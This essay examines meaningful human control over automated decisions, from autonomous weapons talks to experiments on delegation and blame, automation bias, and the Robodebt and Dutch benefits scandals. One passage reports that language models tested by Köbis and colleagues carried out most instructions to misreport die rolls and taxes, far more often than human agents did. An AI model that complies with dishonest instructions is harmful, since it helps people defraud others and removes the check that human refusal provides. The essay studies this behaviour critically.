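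States also mean different things by control. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose its own methods, while Austria insists that humans must always remain in control. All three could join the consensus because "control" can describe a person who approves each strike or one who set the terms weeks earlier.

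The treaty's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not decide whether it will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) explains that the expert group is to recommend whether it should be.

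The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Worries about control and responsibility are enough to explain a ban on unpredictable weapons. But a ban on targeting people would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon whose commander accepted responsibility for every death, so it needs a further reason, and dignity is an obvious candidate.

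## What experiments show about delegation, blame and respect

A treaty against weapons that target people has to be based on a view about what people are owed, which no experiment can supply. But both arguments for human control also depend on psychological claims, and researchers have tested versions of all of them. Critics of delegation expect people to behave worse when someone or something else decides, and overseers to feel that the results are not their doing. Critics of robot judges expect people to feel slighted when a robot judges them.

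Studies use the word "responsibility" for different things. *Felt* responsibility is a person's sense that a result was her doing. *Attributed* responsibility is what other people assign to her when they blame or punish her. *Actual* responsibility depends on whether she meets the conditions for it, such as control and knowledge. In the welfare office, the officer may feel terrible about the wrong refusal even though she had no time to open the file. The claimant may blame her because her name is on the override procedure. But if the head skipped the obvious tests, he is the one actually to blame. An experimenter can measure the officer's feelings with a questionnaire, and the claimant's blame by letting the claimant punish someone. To reach a conclusion about the head, the experimenter also needs a moral argument.

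### Asking a machine to cheat

People may find it easier to cheat if someone else works out the details. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegating to machines has this effect. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one US cent for every point they reported. An honest person could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported a six every time would get 60.

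In the first study, with 597 people, some participants reported their own rolls, and about 95 per cent of them were honest. The others had to let a program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways:

- Some *wrote rules* saying what the program should report for each possible roll. About 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- Some *chose examples* to train the program, from three sets in which the reports were accurate, sometimes too high or always six. About 50 per cent chose the accurate set.
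- Some *set a goal* on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", with five positions in between. About 15 per cent chose accuracy.

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main results still held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers themselves, and when they changed the dial's labels.

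The head of the welfare office could instruct his model in similar ways. He could write out the conditions for the benefit, train the model on files from an office known for refusing people, or tell the supplier to reduce spending. The last two would let him cause wrongful refusals without asking for them. He would still be responsible for them if he knew what the model was likely to do. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a program would learn from each set of examples, the most common answers were correct. Most people who chose the set of sixes could therefore have known what the program would learn from it.

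This result is a difficulty for the view that control over whether to delegate is enough. People in the second study had that control, and many of those who delegated used the program to cheat. The result better supports defenders of meaningful human control, who also care about what the delegator tells the machine and whether she understands the consequences. It does not suggest that a responsibility gap exists, because the people who cheated were plainly responsible for the cheating.

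Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest, which a vague instruction may reduce. They inferred this from what participants did. They also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear interpretation of the answers, so the study does not show that people who delegated felt less responsible.

#### When the delegate can refuse

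In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as human agents who earned more if they followed the instructions. The results did not clearly show that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, participants had to declare earnings and pay a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross. Here they asked machines to cheat slightly more, intending them to declare 82.9 per cent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 per cent for human agents.

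The human and machine agents themselves differed much more. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. The machines carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. A general reminder about fairness and integrity made the machines somewhat less likely to comply. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each instruction, worked best, but a designer would have to write a separate ban for each task.

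This supports Susienka's worry about losing caseworkers who object to bad rules. If the head told 30 caseworkers to reject eligible people, some would probably refuse, and one might tell a newspaper. But the models that Köbis and colleagues tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are several generations old, so the rates may be out of date. The sums were also tiny, and participants had no colleagues or managers to encourage or restrain them.

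After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants. Köbis and colleagues suggest that doing such tasks oneself should be the default. That might work for someone's own tax return, but the head of an office with 10,000 claims to decide has much stronger reasons to delegate.

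### Delegating to other people

People use human agents, as well as machines, for selfish purposes. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which a person repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One reason was that people tended to pick the agents who would give least, so they didn't have to tell an agent to be selfish. A welfare office can do something similar by choosing the supplier whose model refuses the most claims.

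Delegation does not always have this effect. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to keep the decision or hand it over, and those who kept it gave less than agents did. Perhaps the most selfish people kept the decision to be sure of the result. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from machines in a game where members of a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Because the loss is shared, a delegator has a selfish reason to want a cooperative machine, unlike a welfare office that saves money by refusing claims.

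Good instructions may not be enough either. In the *Delegated Social Responsibility* (2026) experiment, people who hired an agent set targets that took account of fairness to a third party, but the agents' average transfer to that party was negative. The contract's unenforceable terms still affected what agents did. The head's terms may therefore make some difference even when he cannot check every result, at least if his delegates are people.

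#### Shifting the blame

The most careful evidence on who gets blamed comes from Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), in which 920 students in Zurich played several versions of one game. Each group had an A, a B and two Cs. A could split 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one for each C. In the main version, A could also leave the choice to B. One of the Cs could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher measured responsibility by the points taken.

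In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which everyone knew would choose the unfair split four times in ten. The Cs took these points on average:

| How the unfair split came about | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose it (main version) | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A chose it (die version) | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
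| A delegated and the die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

By delegating to B, A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment, and most of it fell on B. The As seemed to expect this, since only 17 per cent of them delegated when the Cs could not punish anyone, compared with 56 per cent when the Cs could. Each condition had only about 35 As, so these percentages are rough, but the difference between them is statistically significant. In a ten-round version, the Cs never learned to punish delegators more, and the As delegated more often as they gained experience.

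Like the die and unlike B, a model cannot lose anything through punishment. When A used the die, the Cs took more than twice as many points from him as when he used B. This supports the view that responsibility survives delegation to machines, since people apparently blame whoever chose the delegate when they cannot blame the delegate itself. But A still lost about a third fewer points than if he had made the unfair choice himself, and the other players' losses did not make up the difference, so the total fell from 4.99 to 3.66. Delegating to a person moved the blame, while delegating to chance also reduced the total. Matthias predicted roughly this for learning machines, although the result concerns the blame people assign, not the blame anyone deserves.

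It is also unclear how closely people would treat a model like a die. They know a die has no reasons, but they may think a model has judged the case and blame it as if it were B. The head might then escape more blame by using a model than A did by using the die.

#### A measure of responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a simple formula to explain whom people punish. A person's responsibility is her share in raising the probability of the bad result. Suppose the probability was *p* before anyone acted and *q* after A delegated, with *q* greater than *p*. Once B chooses the unfair split, the probability is 1, so their shares are:

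A: (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)

If people expected an unfair split one time in five, and A's delegating to B raised this to two in five, A would have a quarter of the responsibility for an unfair split and B three-quarters. If A uses a die instead and the result is an unfair split, he is fully responsible if using the die made that split more likely and not responsible otherwise, because the measure assigns no responsibility to chance. This measure explained more of the punishment than measures based on the result or on people's intentions.

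In the welfare office case, the formula's result depends on whether the woman, who is self-employed, is compared with all claimants or only with other self-employed ones. Caseworkers got three per cent of all claims wrong and the model gets two per cent wrong, so on the first comparison the head lowered the probability of a mistake. If the model counts as chance, nobody is responsible for the wrong refusal under the formula. But the model gets 20 per cent of self-employed people's claims wrong. If caseworkers got three per cent of those wrong too, the head greatly raised the probability of a mistake about someone like her, and under the formula he is fully responsible. The formula has no rule for choosing between the two comparisons. The head's actual responsibility depends partly on whether he knew, or should have found out, that the model made more mistakes with self-employed claimants.

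### What overseers feel

An office might have a person approve a machine's proposals so that someone remains responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied how much choice that person needs in order to feel responsible. They had 274 people watch ten short videos of a delivery drone that flew by itself until something went wrong, such as bad weather. Six actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from.

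In each of the first nine rounds, one of the available actions was correct. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. Afterwards they rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had played a smaller part in causing the crash and knew less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. Accuracy improved only in the single-action group, but the design almost guaranteed this, because the AI always left the correct action available and participants just had to accept it. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than two per cent of decisions.

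Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. This is plausible, but each group had only about 70 people, so the study could have missed small differences between groups. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone crashed.

The design leaves two ways to read the main result. Participants with a single action could avoid every crash in the first nine rounds by accepting it, so they usually saw only the last crash. Those with more choice also crashed through their own mistakes and may have had those crashes in mind when they answered. In that case, they felt more responsible because they were more responsible. But nobody could have prevented the last crash. If everyone was thinking of that one, they were not responsible for the outcome, just as John was not responsible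 for the child's death because the sharks would have stopped him from saving the child. The participants with more buttons felt responsible anyway, perhaps because they seemed to have a choice.

On the second reading, an office could misuse this research. Suppose the officer's screen offers only "confirm refusal", and the head adds a second button that sends the file to a queue nobody reads. The officer might feel more responsible and accept more of the blame, although she would have no more control than before. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and say that regulators should not accept them as human oversight.

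This evidence supports the view that someone who can only approve a machine's output lacks the control that responsibility requires. It gives less support to the view that an overseer must have every option, since removing up to four of the six options did not noticeably change how people felt. The accuracy results slightly support the case for machine decisions, because people did better only when they had no real choice. With a less reliable AI, however, that arrangement would have forced them to accept its mistakes.

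Participants also blamed the machine. Faas and colleagues discuss this as a sign that people treat AI as a moral agent, which it is not on most philosophical accounts. They state in their abstract that judgements about the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions, but in their results they report a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. The statement "the system was responsible" is also ambiguous, because someone might agree with it about a faulty brake without thinking that the brake had done anything wrong.

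### How fair a machine's decision seems

Research on people subject to decisions mostly measures how fair a procedure seems, which is related to respect but not the same thing. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which Americans read about legal decisions. In the first, a man sought a refund for a camera, asked for bail on a drugs charge, or awaited his sentence for manslaughter, and he lost in every version. The versions differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. The texts described both kinds of judge as highly competent.

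Participants thought the human proceedings were fairer, which Chen and colleagues call a "human-AI fairness gap". But a hearing made both kinds of judge seem fairer, even when John had to speak to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Understandable reasoning also helped narrow the gap. People rated an algorithm that offered a hearing or clear reasons about as fair as a human judge who did not.

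The gap is some evidence that people want a human decision-maker. The other results fit better with the view that a machine's decision can be just if the person affected gets reasons and a chance to respond. The best explanation Chen and colleagues found for the gap was that participants thought human judges were more accurate and thorough. Doubts about whether the judge understood John's position, or whether John had a chance to speak, mattered less. If that is right, most participants did not share Tasioulas's main concern, which is not about accuracy.

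Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is exploratory. People who dislike the idea of a robot judge may rate its accuracy low because of that dislike, rather than the other way around. Participants were told that the algorithm was very accurate, but some may not have believed it. Better evidence about real systems might change their minds if their objection was about accuracy.

The welfare office is closer to the cases in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, which concern predictive policing, school admissions and matching refugees to places. Participants read about four arrangements that differed in how much the government left to the machine. This design is useful because few public bodies choose between a person working alone and a machine working alone.

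In the newest study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the fairness gap could be reduced by having a human consult an algorithm's recommendation but keep the final say. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made in this way, by a human alone, or by an algorithm alone.

An office should be careful about relying on such ratings. People who read that a human kept the final say may imagine her studying the file, when she has only 58 seconds for it. If they rate the arrangement as fair for that reason, their approval depends on a false belief, as would the approval of the claimant whose kind adjudicator had no power to change the result.

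Reading about John Smith is also different from losing one's own income. A real claimant might care more about the result and less about who reached it, or she might find it humiliating to plead with a machine. Even a good measure of her feelings would not settle what she was owed, because an official can wrong someone without her noticing, and a man who gets a correct and courteous refusal may feel insulted only because he expected the money. Susienka's argument concerns whether people receive recognition respect, so a claimant who didn't mind the model's decision would not refute it. But if most claimants preferred the model after learning how both procedures worked, it would be harder to argue that using it insults them.

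### From feelings and blame to actual responsibility

People's judgements about blame can be evidence of who is responsible if those people know the facts and respond to the relevant ones. The Cs in Bartling and Fischbacher's game knew who had chosen what. But they took 1.31 points from an A who delegated to B when B chose unfairly, and only 0.24 when B chose fairly. When A delegated to a die instead, they took 2.98 points after an unfair result and 0.56 after a fair one. Whether the result was fair or unfair, A had done the same thing and had no further influence on it.

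If blame should depend only on what a person controls, this difference is a mistake, but someone who accepts moral luck may think the Cs were right. The experiment doesn't show which view is correct, because one needs a view about luck before treating the Cs' judgements as evidence. The Cs were also victims of the unfair split, so their punishments may have expressed anger as well as judgement.

Patterns of blame matter more on P. F. Strawson's approach, which explains responsibility through attitudes such as resentment. Even then, people can resent the wrong person. Their blame of the officer would be stronger evidence of her responsibility if it persisted after they learned about her 58 seconds, the head's decisions and the supplier's tests. In the ten-round version of the game, people's reactions were stable, but the Cs were not asked to reconsider them in light of such information.

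How responsible people feel can affect how responsible they are, because it can change what they do. An officer who feels that nothing depends on her may stop reading files and so know less about the refusals she approves. If she could have helped the claimants and merely lost interest, she is at fault. If the office gave her a screen on which reading the files made no difference to the outcome, most of the fault lies with the people who designed or chose it. The drone study offers only weak evidence of such an effect. Participants with one available action decided faster, but the reasons people gave for their choices suggested that they stayed engaged throughout.

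The experiments bear more directly on moral responsibility through the knowledge condition, even if ordinary people are poor judges of responsibility. Research showing that vague goals encourage cheating, and that people with only one option feel less responsible, makes those effects easier to foresee. A head who tells his supplier to "reduce spending" and gives the officer a single button could once have said that he had no idea what might follow. He can no longer use that excuse if he has read the research or if his job requires him to know about it.

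## Whether people can in fact override a machine or take decisions back

Knowing how a model goes wrong helps the head of the office only if somebody there can reverse its decisions or do its work instead. Statements on human control often assume that anyone with the right to intervene is also able to. Researchers have tested this assumption for single decisions, but most of the evidence on whole kinds of decision comes from public scandals.

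### What each power requires

Overriding a machine means reversing a single decision, while reclaiming decisions means ending the delegation. People need time, information, authority and skill to do either, but in different amounts. To reclaim decisions, they also need staff, records and a working alternative.

| What it takes | To override one refusal | To reclaim all claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Half an hour with the file | Months to hire and train people |
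| Information | The claimant's evidence | Error rates for each group of claimants |
| Authority | Permission to reverse a decision | Power to end the contract and move the budget |
| Skill | Knowing the benefit rules | Enough people who still know them |
| Staff | One officer | About 31 full-time officers |
| Records | One file | Every open file, in a form people can read |
| Working alternative | None, since the model keeps running | Forms, software and procedures that work without the model |

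The officer has the authority to override any refusal but only about 58 seconds for each claim. Suppose the head's contract lets him drop the model at a day's notice, but he dismissed the caseworkers when he installed it. If he drops it, the one remaining officer can decide 320 claims a month, and the other 9,680 will pile up. If hiring and training take six months, about 58,000 people will be waiting by the end. For someone with no income, a long wait may be worse than a two per cent risk of a mistake, so the head will probably keep the model running. His exit clause then gives him little more control than a disconnected button would, although he is responsible for having dismissed the people he would need to use it.

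He could more easily take back only the 500 monthly claims from self-employed people, since two officers could decide those with care.

### When review makes things worse

Even an officer with plenty of time may not improve on the model, because she can also reverse decisions that were right. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *p* the share of wrong decisions that she corrects, and *q* the share of right decisions that she wrongly reverses. After her review, the error rate is

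*e* − *pe* + *q*(1 − *e*)

Her review therefore reduces errors only if

*q*(1 − *e*) < *pe*

The model gets two per cent of its decisions wrong. If the officer catches half of those mistakes, *q*, the share of right decisions she reverses, must stay below about one per cent for her review to reduce the total. Out of 10,000 claims, she corrects 100 of the 200 wrong decisions. If she also reverses one per cent of the 9,800 right ones, she adds 98 mistakes, so her review removes only two overall. If she reverses two per cent, she adds 196, which leaves 96 more mistakes than the model made alone. An officer in a hurry might catch only a tenth of the mistakes, and *q* would then have to stay below about 0.2 per cent.

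These limits are strict because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the officer ignores the model, decides every claim afresh and, like the old caseworkers, gets three per cent wrong. She then catches 97 per cent of the model's mistakes but also overturns three per cent of its right decisions, so the office ends up with 300 mistakes instead of 200. To improve on the model, she has to know when to trust it over her own judgement, which is a different skill from deciding claims.

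The limit on *q* is higher where the model makes more mistakes. It gets 20 per cent of self-employed people's claims wrong, so an officer who catches half of those mistakes does more good than harm as long as *q* is below 12.5 per cent. For everybody else, *q* has to be below about 0.5 per cent. Review therefore helps most when the office already knows which claims the model is more likely to get wrong.

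Whether review helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the officer reviews only the 4,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, her review can do more good than harm with *q* as high as about five per cent. To know whether the review helps, an office needs some way to estimate *p* and *q*, such as slipping files with known answers into her queue.

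### Why overseers miss mistakes and add new ones

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that most of the research suggests it does not. He used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism applies to overriding a machine, not to taking decisions back from it.

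Part of the trouble is *automation bias*, a tendency to defer to automated systems, which lowers *p*. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice against evidence in front of them. The European Union's AI Act mentions this bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Green gives the example of police in London who used live facial recognition and judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

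Other overseers override too often or in the wrong cases, which raises *q*. American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and they have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score. Green calls such overrides detrimental. The racial difference is good evidence for that. The detentions alone are weaker evidence, because a judge may give public safety more weight than the tool's designers did, and counting overrides cannot show which of them was right.

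The usual remedies do not work well. Green cites studies in which explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions well, and sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. He is more hopeful about asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. The welfare officer would then have to spend half an hour reading the whole file first, and the office bought the model to save that time.

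Green also draws on an old observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those same people to check the machine. Checking may well be harder than doing the task, because the overseer has to judge both the case and the machine's answer.

Green concludes that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency using it should improve it or stop using it. He would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. People would then exercise control mainly when deciding whether to delegate. That seems right for a tool with a high error rate, but less obviously right for a model that is correct 98 per cent of the time, where a few well-chosen overrides could remove much of the remaining harm.

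### Staff who resisted faulty scores

The best evidence that people can override well comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, a worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. A technical fault then caused the tool to calculate some scores from wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the correct values.

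*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this accident to compare the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, but about 30 per cent of the others. Their choices seem to have been good, since after an investigation social workers accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

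The workers resisted false alarms less well. They investigated 66 per cent of all the reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They were not necessarily wrong to investigate the 57 per cent, since the call itself may have given them a reason to do so. One also cannot simply put these percentages into the formula for *p* and *q*, because the score was only one consideration for the workers, whereas the welfare office has rules that settle who qualifies.

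De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did so well, because they studied records of past decisions. They suggest it helped that the workers could still see the original records, had time to look at them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. The welfare officer has the records but not the time. Her position is also weaker because a refusal goes out unless somebody stops it, whereas in Allegheny County a person decided about every call.

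The workers corrected many individual scores, but apparently nobody concluded from this that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might also have come to trust that display and stopped reading the records. Even when workers override a tool well, their managers may not learn what they need to know to take decisions back from it. If the welfare officer reverses 40 refusals of self-employed people in a month, somebody has to count the reversals and ask why the cases are so alike.

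### Overseers and discrimination

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants knew which AI they had, and those with the generic one knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

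Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The AI's bias still affected their choices as a group, but no single choice would have revealed this. An overseer who remembers rejecting the machine's advice many times may sincerely believe that it has not influenced her.

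The participants' own preferences among applicants influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one. The 13 interviewed afterwards put their company's interests ahead of their own views of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The welfare office could do this quite cheaply by telling the officer which of her decisions a second reader disagreed with.

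The study is large, but its applicants were strangers who had added up numbers or played a game about trust for a few euros. Participants also had no rule for deciding who deserved the job. The results probably apply better to decisions that involve discretion, such as emergency payments, than to checking whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit.

### Losing the skill

The workers in Allegheny County had learned their job without the tool. People who stop doing a task may get worse at it, and would then find it harder to override or replace a machine.

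The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In August 2025 *Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find adenomas. The study covered only procedures that the doctors did without the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

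Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI partly explained it. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the mix of patients may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had made the doctors less skilled.

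A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. After they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not clearly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

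The two studies could both be right. They measured different growths, and the Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also gained practice during the trial, which may have hidden some loss of skill. The studies leave it uncertain whether using AI for a few months makes doctors worse at working without it.

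Neither study is much evidence about what happens when delegation is longer and more complete. The doctors all kept performing colonoscopies themselves, but caseworkers whose office delegates every claim stop deciding claims. After five years most of them will have left, and their replacements will never have learned to decide claims. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same worry about call workers hired after the tool arrived.

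A welfare office could guard against this by having people decide, say, 320 claims a month without seeing the model's output. That would take one officer's whole month. It would keep somebody in practice and let the office regularly compare people's decisions with the model's, so it might be a better use of the officer's time than glancing at 10,000 files.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several accidents involving automated systems, and their media coverage, to show how people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what happened. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. An operator who is blamed may have been careless, so she is a moral crumple zone only if some of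 the blame she receives belongs to someone with more control.

Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. Green recounts that the companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. The detective bore some blame because he could have checked the match more carefully, but he had not chosen to give officers such an unreliable tool.

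#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows a different pattern. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. A computer compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the second half. She earned A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit and demand money back, although she had reported everything correctly. The calculation involved no machine learning, and anyone who saw it could have found the mistake.

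Compliance officers noticed that the debts were wrong, and one of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in 2017, but she had no power to stop the scheme. Members of an appeals tribunal did have power over individual cases, and from 2017 they repeatedly set aside debts based on averaging. The department did not challenge these rulings, but it did not apply them to anyone else either, so the scheme kept making the same mistake.

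Ministers and the heads of the departments could have ended the scheme at any time. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before it began, that averaging might be unlawful. The government abandoned averaging only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

The people with the most control over the scheme were eventually held responsible for it, and frontline staff did not take most of the blame. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name in 2023, and in 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

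But for four years the people who received the letters bore the impact. They had to find old payslips to disprove debts that the government had not established, and some who could not disprove a debt paid it. The recipients had even less control than the compliance officers. The idea of a moral crumple zone fits Robodebt only if it includes the people subject to a decision as well as the operators.

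#### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

More people took part in individual decisions in the Dutch benefits affair, but it still went badly wrong. From 2013 the tax authority's model gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials reviewed the riskiest by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. They therefore had little basis for disagreeing with the score, although they had the authority to do so.

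The model was only part of the problem. Tax officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over small errors, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. A right to a human decision helps people only if the person deciding can and will decide differently. Parents who appealed got a human decision, but the judge applied the same harsh rule.

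Here too, someone inside the organisation had seen the problem. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Her superiors or ministers could have stopped the recoveries, and parliament could have changed the law, but nobody did so until parents, journalists and a few members of parliament had pressed them for years.

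The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but Mark Rutte also led the next one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the tax authority. The data protection authority fined it, which moved money from one part of the state to another. The cabinet therefore took political responsibility, but individuals received very little blame. As in Australia, the first people to suffer were the claimants, whom officials had treated as fraudsters.

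These cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that an operator is most at risk of taking the blame when the harm is a single event and the operator can be named. The Detroit arrest was one event with a named detective, while Robodebt and the Dutch affair harmed thousands of people in the same way, which made it hard to blame any one official. The case of the woman whose claim the welfare office refused is more like the Detroit one. If she complains alone, the head can say that the officer should have caught the mistake, but he will find that much harder if a hundred self-employed claimants compare their letters.

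### Agents that take many small steps

A welfare model makes one recognisable decision about each person, whereas an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, few of which look like decisions. Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise much of their control over agents before and after the agents act. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise automated machinery, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine what to do, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because people's attention drifts.

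Programmers met this problem early because they use agents to write software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a developer whose team went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. To read 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week, a reviewer would have to read more than eight a minute and do nothing else, which would leave them about as badly off as the welfare officer. The paper also cites research suggesting that experienced developers control agents mainly by giving instructions, approving plans and testing the results.

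Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, including its scheduling and payroll. She could not have reviewed the code line by line. Instead she kept control at a few points:

- She approved or changed the plan for each feature before an agent wrote any code.
- She tried out the result on a private copy of the system.
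- Nothing reached the real system without her explicit approval.
- The agents had no access to the real data.
- She decided which lessons the agents would carry over into later sessions.

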